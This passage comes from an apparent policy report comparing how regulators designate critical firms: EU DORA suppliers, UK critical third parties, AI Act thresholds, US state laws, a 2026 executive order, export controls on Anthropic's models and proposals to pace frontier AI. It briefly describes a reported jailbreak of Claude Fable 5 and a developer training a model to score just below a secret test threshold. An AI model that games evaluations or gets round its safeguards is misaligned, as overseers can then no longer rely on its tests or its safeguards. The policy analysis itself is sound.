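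The authorities must update the list every year, and new contract data could lead them to remove a supplier that banks have stopped using. Article 31 lets an unlisted supplier ask to be added but gives a listed one no procedure for requesting removal.

### The 19 companies on the first list

The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they had collected the registers, assessed the suppliers with national supervisors, and heard from those they considered critical. The announcement gave no figures on objections, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company persuaded the authorities not to list it.

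ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, which fall roughly into six groups:

| Main business | Companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Consulting and IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Software and IT infrastructure | IBM, Kyndryl, SAP |
| Telecommunications and networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
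| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services, LSEG Data and Risk |

The list includes no specialist AI developers, but it does include the cloud companies that host many developers' models, and two of these, Google and Microsoft, also build their own. A bank that uses a Google model through Google Cloud is already buying from a listed supplier, while one that contracts directly with OpenAI or Anthropic is not, even if the model runs on a listed company's computers.

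AI developers are probably absent partly because the first-step tests count only critical or important functions. A bank whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails would probably not classify that contract as critical. Banks have since started using AI for more important work. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes European Central Bank research showing that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. The ECB warned that relying on the same few AI providers could expose firms to shared risks, even if they used AI for different tasks.

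Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December thought specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for the list in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in coming under the regime, but there was no timetable. The list apparently still had its original 19 names, although its annual update was due.

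The first list also drew criticism for the companies it left out. A-Team Insight contrasted it with a series of disruptive incidents at unlisted suppliers. On the day the authorities published the list, an outage at Cloudflare, an unlisted company that carries a large share of web traffic, made many websites unavailable. Such an outage is a good reason to check whether the registers capture services that banks use indirectly. It does not prove that the authorities wrongly omitted a supplier, because their criteria concern how much finance depends on the supplier, not how often it fails.

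### What being listed entails

Each listed company's lead overseer is whichever of the three authorities supervises the customers with the most assets. The overseer examines the company's security, plans for keeping services running, incident reporting, and how easily customers can take their data elsewhere. It can demand documents, inspect the company and issue recommendations. CeFPro Connect notes that listed companies also pay annual oversight fees.

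If a company refuses to provide information, admit inspectors or report on what it has done about a recommendation, the overseer must impose a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. A company with annual turnover of €100 billion earns about €274 million a day, so the maximum would be

1% × €274 million × 182 days ≈ €500 million,

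or about 0.5% of a year's turnover. The AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is six times as high.

These penalties do not apply to a company that cooperates but rejects the recommendation itself. Instead, according to CeFPro Connect, non-compliance could lead to public notices, or supervisors could force banks and insurers to suspend their use of the company's service. Suspension is a powerful threat, but it is awkward to carry out because suppliers are on the list when customers cannot easily replace them.

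Oversight is weaker outside the EU. Financial firms may use a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. The overseer can inspect premises abroad only if the company consents and the local authority does not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the list includes some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. The same problem would arise with a US AI developer, whose European office may hold the contracts with banks while the engineers who build and secure the model work in California.

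### Asking to be listed

A supplier that is not on the list can apply to join it, according to EIOPA's *DORA oversight* page. The supplier pays a fixed fee of €50,000 and submits a reasoned application, and the authorities reply within six months. They apply the same criteria as in their own assessments, so an AI developer has to show that the financial sector depends on it, whereas it can join the EU's Code of Practice voluntarily.

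A company might want extra supervision because banks may feel safer buying from a supplier that an EU authority examines, although they remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. Listing can also reduce the number of authorities a supplier has to deal with, because once the lead overseer has adopted its annual plan, national supervisors can take measures against the supplier only with the overseer's agreement. Applying also lets a developer tell the authorities about recent growth before the next annual assessment.

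These incentives make self-reporting more plausible under DORA than under the AI Act, where a developer that reports its model takes on duties and gets little in return. They are strongest for companies that want banks as customers. A developer with a dangerous model but few business users would gain nothing from applying and would probably fail the criteria.

### The Treasury's list in the United Kingdom

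The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", but a government department makes the final decision. The Treasury designates suppliers, generally on recommendations from the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026) reports that the Treasury also consults the suppliers.

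Parliament created the power in 2023, and the Treasury first used it on Friday 10 July 2026, when it announced the designation of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. All four are also on the EU's list. The designations took effect the following Monday. The regulators could begin so quickly because their general rules, in force since January 2025, apply to a supplier as soon as the Treasury designates it. The UK's competition regulator, by contrast, writes conduct requirements only after it has designated a company.

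The Treasury has not named an AI developer, but Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes the four designations as part of a rolling programme, with more to come. The regulators will periodically review whether each supplier still belongs on the list, and the Treasury will decide on any removals. The regulators cannot add a supplier on their own. A minister trying to attract investment from an AI company could ignore their recommendation to designate it, but would have to answer to Parliament if the company's failure later stopped payments.

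### What customers' records can reveal about AI

DORA's most useful feature for AI regulation is that authorities can find a supplier through its customers' registers, without having to wait for it to report itself. With systemic-risk models, the Commission largely has to wait for developers to report themselves. A supplier would also struggle to understate its importance under DORA, because hundreds of banks report their contracts separately and their supervisors can ask to see the full registers.

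The Commission could use similar records to judge a model's reach under Annex XIII. If hospitals, banks and power companies recorded which models their software relied on, officials could trace many of Juniper's 100 million indirect users back to it. This would be expensive, since most organisations outside finance don't keep such a register. Even in finance, stakeholders told the authorities that representative data on how firms depend on one another's technology would be very difficult to obtain.

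Contract records would miss Larch, which lets anyone download its model for free. A bank that runs the model on its own computers may have no contract with Larch to report. Contract records would also miss a model that a developer uses only internally, because that model has no customers.

Above all, a register measures how much others depend on a supplier, which is little guide to what a model can do. DORA's overseers check whether a service is secure and reliable, and would have no reason to test whether the model behind it could help someone make a biological weapon. They would not notice a developer like Cedar, which has a dangerous model and hardly any customers.

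To find Cedar, a regulator would need records from the companies that supply AI developers. Cloud providers know which customers rent thousands of chips for months at a time, and chipmakers know who buys their chips. A regulator could use these records to check a developer's own estimate of its training computation, or to find a developer that had made no report. The records would be more useful for finding very large training runs than a small one like Cedar's. Cedar's model learned from the outputs of a stronger model. That model's developer might have the best evidence about Cedar, because it could notice a customer collecting outputs on an unusual scale.

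## Naming companies instead of models in the United States

Once financial supervisors have listed a critical supplier, they oversee the company and not just one of its products. Ball and Ramakrishnan want American law on frontier AI to apply to companies too, but without an authority choosing them. Their self-executing definition would cover any developer that spends enough on research. In 2026 the federal government did almost the reverse, making decisions about individual models without publishing a definition.

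### The case for covering developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with the weaknesses of training computation as a trigger. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when given more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. A computation threshold in US law would therefore have the same two faults as the EU's, missing some capable models and covering more and more ordinary ones.

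Computation is also hard to count. A law has to settle whether the total includes computation spent on synthetic data, restarted training runs and failed techniques. The European Commission has answered some of these questions in its guidelines, but each US state could answer them differently, so a model might be covered in one state and not in another. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's hardest example, a covered model discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. The law must either track how the successor was developed or leave it uncovered.

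A legislature could write dangerous capabilities into the law instead of using proxies for them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for those capabilities. Researchers also disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Regulation of frontier AI is partly meant to answer these questions, so it would be odd to require the answers before the law applies to anyone.

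Their next premise is that some risks do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm and use it to build its own models, or an employee might sabotage a company's security systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a company has a highly capable agent with no sensitive knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has the knowledge but cannot do much with it. Regulators who examined only the stronger model would miss what someone could do with both.

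Finally, they argue that companies change more slowly than their models. US regulators approve medicines one at a time because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise many financial firms as a whole because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous. Frontier AI is more like banking, since a developer can keep changing a model, its safeguards and the software around it after release.

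These premises support two separate conclusions. The problems with computation and capabilities concern the trigger, which decides who is covered, while the stolen algorithm and the pair of models concern the duties. A law could combine a model-based trigger with company-wide duties by imposing those duties on anyone who has trained a model above some threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this combination as a sensible intermediate step. Their argument about duties is more convincing, because better measurements of models would not help with a stolen algorithm.

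### A billion-dollar trigger

Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on research and development aimed at general-purpose models with roughly human abilities. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. They also suggest counting only the money spent on computing, or combining a spending test with a computation test.

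Because planned spending counts, the law would apply to a well-funded newcomer before it had a model to test. The law would also stop applying to a company automatically once its spending fell far enough. A company that spent $1.2 billion in 2027 and $900 million a year after that would no longer be covered from 1 January 2029, even if millions of people still used the models it built in 2027.

One objection is that a developer could split its research among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this trick. Banking regulators, for example, treat companies under common control as one, and labour law has a similar test for businesses that operate as a single enterprise. With so few companies at the frontier, evasion would also be easy to spot. This reply seems right, and DORA's supervisors already assess suppliers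 as whole groups.

Cedar, with its dangerous model and small budget, is a more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, covering large developers may not be enough. They still think covering them would be necessary, because the most advanced models would pose risks of their own. To address the remaining risk, they consider a separate regime for smaller firms, if there are few enough of them, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Restrictions on who may possess a powerful model might also be needed, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They admit they have no very good answer. In a footnote they say a law might also cover any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, which would reach Cedar, but they would use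 such a trigger with caution.

A critic could also say that spending is no better a proxy for danger than computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan defend proxies because the law uses them all the time, and they expect a spending threshold to need updating less often. But much of a developer's spending goes on computing, so efficiency gains weaken both proxies. At the prices used for Elm's training run, 10^26 operations would cost about $112 million. A careful company could train a model far above SB 1047's threshold while spending well under $1 billion.

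Spending can also be hard to count. If a developer buys $4 billion of chips and uses them for five years, it has spent either $4 billion this year or $800 million a year, depending on the accounting rule, and only the first figure meets the threshold. Accountants have more practice with such questions than anyone has with counting computing operations, which gives a spending test a modest advantage. Its larger advantage is that a company that spends a billion dollars on mediocre models can afford to comply, so wrongly including it does less harm than wrongly including a small firm.

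### Three state laws

By August 2026 three states, California, New York and Illinois, had laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to companies but identifies them partly by the models they train. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It is a *large* frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Including affiliates' revenue prevents a company from avoiding the heavier duties by training its models through a subsidiary with little revenue.

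No official decides whether a company meets this definition, and none can add a company that falls outside it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. There is no register of developers, but large developers must publish their safety frameworks. Publishing one shows that a company considers itself covered, so outsiders can compile a rough list. They cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing is below the thresholds or breaking the law, a problem *The California Report* called null compliance. Because the thresholds are so high, this uncertainty affects only a few companies, most of them well known.

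New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses nearly the same definition but comes closer to creating a register. Large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If the office publishes the names, the list will consist of companies that identified themselves rather than companies the state selected. Illinois's law also appears to bind any developer that meets its definition, without a decision naming it.

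ARI calls the state laws necessary but points out that they do not guarantee an adequate safety framework. A self-executing definition suits duties of this kind because, when a company only has to publish a document, a mistake about who is covered does little harm and the state can manage without hearings.

### The June executive order

The federal government chose to designate models instead. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order does not define the "covered frontier models" it concerns, but it gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of testing models' advanced cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model "should be designated" as covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether to designate a model after consulting other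 officials.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The White House expressly ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence.

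The order therefore provides for designating models, not companies. Its tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The order also attaches no duties to covered models, so a developer whose model the NSA considers covered can, on paper, ignore the framework. By contrast, the European Commission's list of systemic-risk models brings legal obligations and fines.

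Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have used the order to make approval mandatory. The order invokes no statute that would support such a requirement, so the courts would have blocked it. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two models under a different power.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5, which it had recently released to the public, and a related model, Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models down for all customers. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that has sued for records of the government's AI policy, states in its *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic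 was given 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. This account comes from a company with a great deal to lose, and the government has not published its own.

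A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but the department did not publish it or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That Act lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but had apparently never used one to stop all foreigners from using a commercial AI model.

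A private letter is fast, but it gives the company few ways to object. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules on agency procedure and judicial review, so Anthropic could not easily have brought the kind of case that MetLife won against FSOC and had to negotiate instead. By 27 June the department had allowed some access to Mythos 5, which went to a small group of American cybersecurity firms, according to DW. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and by the next day Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide (Bove, Fortune, 2026).

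Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic agreed, as conditions of the withdrawal, to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

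The order initially covered two models, but it led the company to make promises, some of them about models that did not yet exist. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's point about duties. An official worried about how a developer finds and fixes jailbreaks will soon want to regulate the developer's procedures, because the same weakness may reappear in its next model. But the government got these promises by bargaining with a company whose main products it had just taken off the market, and no other developer has to keep them.

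### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, it released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had shown officials the models' capabilities in advance and limited the release at their request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI called the arrangement the best way to reach a broad launch, but did not think it should become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy.

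The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers the system voluntary "in name only" because every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also calls it involuntary preapproval. There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, but they had little need to, because it is difficult to refuse a request from a government that can remove a product within hours.

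Both critics call this licensing. The word fits GPT-5.6 fairly well, because OpenAI waited for permission. Anthropic's case was closer to a recall of a product already on sale. Neither case was a designation of the kind the EU makes.

### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its early August deadline. An official declined to release it, telling Axios that its unclassified status did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September.

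The government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter and its index of documents. One record was a seven-page document from 31 July called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release. The last was a draft executive order, which the government offered as the record of its legal authority. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

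The government cited, among other grounds, an exemption for classified national security information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark, unless somebody classified the framework later or the remark was careless, and a court may have to decide.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If a test of hacking skill were published, hostile governments would learn which abilities worry the NSA most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Protect Democracy accepts this and has not asked for the tests or the thresholds. It wants the procedure, the terms of participation and the names of the participants. Hiding these is much harder to justify, since knowing how to request a decision, or how long one takes, would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

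Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, that the public does not know who has seen the framework or which models it covers. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments, but the government's own index of withheld records supports his observation.

The questions that apply to any designation regime have these answers in the federal practice of 2026:

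| | Voluntary framework | Order to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | A secret threshold of cyber ability | None published | None published |
| Who decides | The NSA director sets the threshold | The Commerce Department | The administration, without naming an official |
| Notice | A developer can ask before release | About 90 minutes, according to Protect Democracy | Talks before the launch |
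| Objection | No enforceable rights under the order | Negotiation after the shutdown | Refusal, at the developer's risk |
| Publication | The government withheld the text | Anthropic announced the order | OpenAI confirmed the limits after media leaks |
| Way out | Not public | Withdrawal after 18 days, with conditions | Clearance after 12 days |

Anthropic itself disclosed the order, while OpenAI confirmed the limits on GPT-5.6 after leaks to the media, according to RANE. A developer that agreed to delay an unannounced model would have no reason to tell anyone, so the public might learn of the delay only through a leak.

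One clear advantage of the practice is its speed. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, an FSOC hearing or a DMA investigation would have left it available for months. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But officials can act quickly and still give their reasons. Even under FSOC's emergency power, a company can get a hearing soon afterwards. Without published reasons, nobody can tell whether Anthropic was the only developer with the problem or only the one that officials noticed. Just Security found it unclear why officials had singled the company out, and pointed to speculation that an earlier dispute with the Department of War was a factor.

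### Proposals for a federal statute

ARI wants Congress to replace this practice with a law covering a handful of well-funded developers. The law would cover a developer that had trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. At Elm's prices, a single run of that size costs slightly more than $100 million, so the two tests now exclude much the same companies. If computing became four times cheaper, the run would cost $28 million, and the spending test would keep small firms out.

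ARI would keep coverage automatic but require a federal regulator to review the computation threshold on a fixed cycle and adjust it. None of the three states appears to give an agency that power. ARI also wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning applies to such a definition, because a company just outside the law would have a reason not to test its model. Government examiners could run the tests at developers already covered, but a newcomer would not yet have examiners.

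Under ARI's plan, senior officials named in the statute could halt a model's development or release in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In Anthropic's case, the Commerce Department would have had until 5:21 pm on Monday 15 June to go to court. The models could have stayed offline while the judge considered the case, but officials would have had to show their evidence within days. The Center for American Progress also wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

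Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation too. In July 2025, Anthropic suggested that transparency rules should cover companies with roughly $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. This definition uses only money and is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's. While protesting against the June order, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute made the process transparent, fair and technically sound. Large developers have an interest in such rules because they would be covered under any plausible threshold and could plan around a published procedure more easily than a sudden government letter.

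The choice of trigger matters most for companies that are unusual in some way. The table applies three of them to five invented developers, of which all but Cedar spend more than $100 million a year on training:

| Developer | Research spending per year | Largest model (operations) | Revenue per year | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | California's heavier duties | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
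| Aspen, a leading laboratory | $3 billion | 5 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Beech, a start-up with nothing on sale | $1.5 billion | 2 × 10^26 | $10 million | Covered | Free | Covered |
| Hickory, a retailer with one large model | $300 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | $40 billion | Free | Covered | Covered |
| Sycamore, which combines many small models | $1.2 billion | 8 × 10^25 | $800 million | Covered | Free | Free |
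| Cedar | $20 million | 10^24 | $5 million | Free | Free | Free |

California's revenue test is the weakest of these measures because it reflects a company's sales more than what it is building. Beech could have the most capable model in the world and face only the lighter duties until its revenue reached the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan had developers like Sycamore in mind when they criticised computation thresholds, and only their clause covers it.

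None of the three applies to Cedar, and none gives an official the power to add it. The NSA's tests could in principle cover Cedar, because they measure what a model can do rather than what it cost, but the framework relies on developers to volunteer their models.

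## Which rivals each procedure would bind, and how soon, after one developer crosses a threshold

In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington dealt with AI developers one at a time, first Anthropic and then OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that officials found capabilities in GPT-5.6 similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. But GPT-5.5 apparently stayed on sale, even though it could already find the same software flaws, according to Anthropic.

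Many people in the industry instead wanted a slowdown that would apply to every leading developer at once. Somebody would then have to decide who the leading developers are.

### Calls for a slowdown

On 4 June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasts this with a report from the day before, in which OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

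In late July, employees of the leading laboratories published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories said the world lacked the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they turned to the government because AI may be safer if all developers slow down together, but a developer that slows down alone risks losing to the rest.

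A slowdown that binds most developers and misses one has the same problem. Suppose that the largest training runs quadruple in size every year. While its rivals pause for 90 days, the missing developer can increase the size of its own runs by a factor of

4^(90/365) ≈ 1.4.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this and asked governments to require it of the others. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. A developer's home country would therefore largely determine when the limits reach it. Amodei wants to make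 sure that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that evaluators confirm it, but he does not propose to halt training.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk supported the plan. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely. A purely voluntary slowdown might therefore have started without Meta. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Anthropic's lead is a good reason not to let the leading company decide which rivals have to slow down, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

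A letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties can verify. It presents this as a stopgap, because AI may advance faster than governments can act. If the laboratories negotiated it among themselves, the first to join the talks would in effect choose which others to include.

On 16 September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU would bring the major laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace frontier AI development. According to Stanciuc, she gave no date and named no companies. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, describe the intended guests as leading US laboratories. They also quote Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who thinks the EU still lacks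 clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that von der Leyen also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries.

An invitation to a meeting is much weaker than a designation. A company can decline without penalty, and it has no duties if the Commission fails to invite it.

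*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further than pacing, with the full text of an example treaty to hold back superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The paper acknowledges that the United States would lose its technological lead under the treaty and that verification could leak sensitive information, but argues that a race would be more dangerous. A treaty binds governments, so each government would still need a way to identify the companies on its own territory, much as national regulators have to put the FSB's bank list into effect.

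### Five developers on day 0

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 (day 0), developer A reports that its newest model can do most of the research needed to build a more capable successor. Leading developers have thresholds for this ability in their own safety policies, and the EU's Code of Practice lists it among the sources of systemic risk, as Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, points out. A regulator wants A and every other developer at the frontier to stop training larger models for 90 days. A has four rivals:

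| Developer | Training computation of its best model | Who uses the model | Should the pause bind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^26 | 90 million people in the EU, and many banks and hospitals | Yes |
| B | 5 × 10^26 | 80 million people in the EU, and many banks and hospitals | Yes |
| C | 8 × 10^24 | A few hundred specialist firms | Yes, because its model is nearly as capable as A's |
| D | 6 × 10^26 | Only D's own researchers | Yes |
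| E, a 50-person subsidiary of a phone maker | 2 × 10^25 | 60 million people in the EU, because the model comes with the phones | No, because its model is two years behind |

The laws on gatekeepers, banks and financial suppliers were not written to regulate frontier AI, so suppose that a legislature copies each procedure into a law that does. The legislature keeps the timetable and the kind of evidence, but replaces a bank's score with a developer's share of the five companies' computation and sets the cut-off at 10%. Suppose also that companies A, B and E meet the gatekeeper law's other numerical tests.

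The table gives the earliest possible day, assuming that the authority has its evidence ready on day 0, rivals use all the time they are allowed for objections, and the authority then decides immediately.

| Procedure | Rivals it catches | Evidence | Earliest day duties begin | Does an objection suspend the duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, by computation | B and E; lawyers disagree about D | The developer's own estimate | Before day 0 | No |
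| AI Act, by Commission decision | C | Annex XIII criteria, above all test results | Day 21, if C gets as long to reply as a developer facing a fine | No, but C can reply to a draft decision first |
| Gatekeeper | B and E | User numbers and company finances | Day 184 | No, but a strong rebuttal delays the designation |
| G-SIB | B and D | Year-end figures from all five developers | Day 672 | There is no objection procedure |
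| FSOC, ordinary | B, C and D, if enough members agree | Anything the council considers relevant | Day 60 | No, but the hearing comes first |
| FSOC, emergency | B, C and D, if enough members agree | The same, gathered in a hurry | Day 0 | No, and the hearing comes afterwards |
| DORA | B | Contracts that customers report | Day 42 | No, but the supplier can reply first |

The AI Act binds B and E quickly because their duties began when training passed 10^25 operations. To avoid them, E would have had to argue in its notification that its model was too far behind the frontier to belong in the class. C can stay out of the class until the Commission designates it, which the Commission has no deadline to do.

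D could argue that the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Pistillo treats the Act's application to internal models as an open question and calls this exemption complex. A model that also helps D build its next commercial product arguably wasn't developed solely for research. If the duties applied only from release, they could begin long after the danger does. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

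The gatekeeper procedure measures reach, so it includes E's harmless model and misses C and D. Day 184 is also an optimistic estimate of when the duties would begin. At the speed of ByteDance's case, they would begin on day 248, and an investigation like the one into Microsoft Edge would add about five months.

The bank method correctly leaves out E, which accounts for about 1% of the computation, and includes B and D, which account for 31% and 37%. It also leaves out C, with 0.5%, unless supervisors make an exception. Its duties begin two years after the date of the data, so duties based on figures from the end of 2026 begin on 1 January 2029. If the largest training runs quadruple every year, they will be almost 13 times as large by then as on day 0.

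Only FSOC could name exactly the right rivals, because its procedure does not depend on a numerical threshold, but it could also name the wrong ones. The council would need both the votes and evidence about C and D, and if it used all the time allowed after a hearing, it would decide on day 120.

### A pause needs a separate power

These laws impose requirements such as testing, extra capital or supervision on the firms they designate, but none imposes a pause. A pause could therefore begin on the days in the table only if the new law attached one to designation.

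The closest existing power in the EU is in the European Commission's *Article 93*, which allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure from a developer where "necessary and appropriate": steps to comply with some of the developer's ordinary duties, measures to reduce a systemic risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. The third kind concerns the supply of a model to customers, so if the Commission took B's model off the EU market, B could still use the same chips to train its successor. D would lose nothing, because it has no model on the market.

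The Commission might argue that a pause in training is a measure to reduce risk, but it can request such measures only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It would have to evaluate each rival separately, because A's report covers only A's model. Article 93 does not mention training, and B could argue that the Commission can tell it to make an existing model safer but not to stop building the next one.

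As worded, the power to restrict a model does not require the developer to be in the systemic-risk class, so the Commission could ask C to withdraw its model without designating C first. Designation matters more for negotiated solutions. Under Article 93, the developer of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments in a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make them binding. If A and B each promised to stop larger training runs for 90 days, this might be the closest thing to a lawful pause under the present Act. But neither would want to promise unless the other did, and C could not make such a binding promise until the Commission had designated it.

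Under its July 2026 regulation on procedure, the European Commission can also order emergency interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case that could lead to a fine. It must find that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage, and it needs prima facie evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A and B have not broken the Act if they have tested, reported and secured their models properly, and C had no duty to notify, on the Commission's own reading. The emergency power is therefore of little use against rivals whose models are dangerous but lawful.

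A legislature that wants a general pause would have to create the power itself, and then choose how to decide whom it binds.

### Do fixed numbers go out of date?

The argument for letting an authority choose which firms to bind begins with the weakness of fixed numerical thresholds, and the EU's experience supports it. In the example, the threshold of 10^25 operations is less than 2% of the largest training run, so the class includes even E, whose model is two years behind.

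But a relative cut-off can stay up to date without giving anybody discretion. A cut-off set at a tenth of the largest run would be 6 × 10^25 in the example, and would cover B and D but not E.

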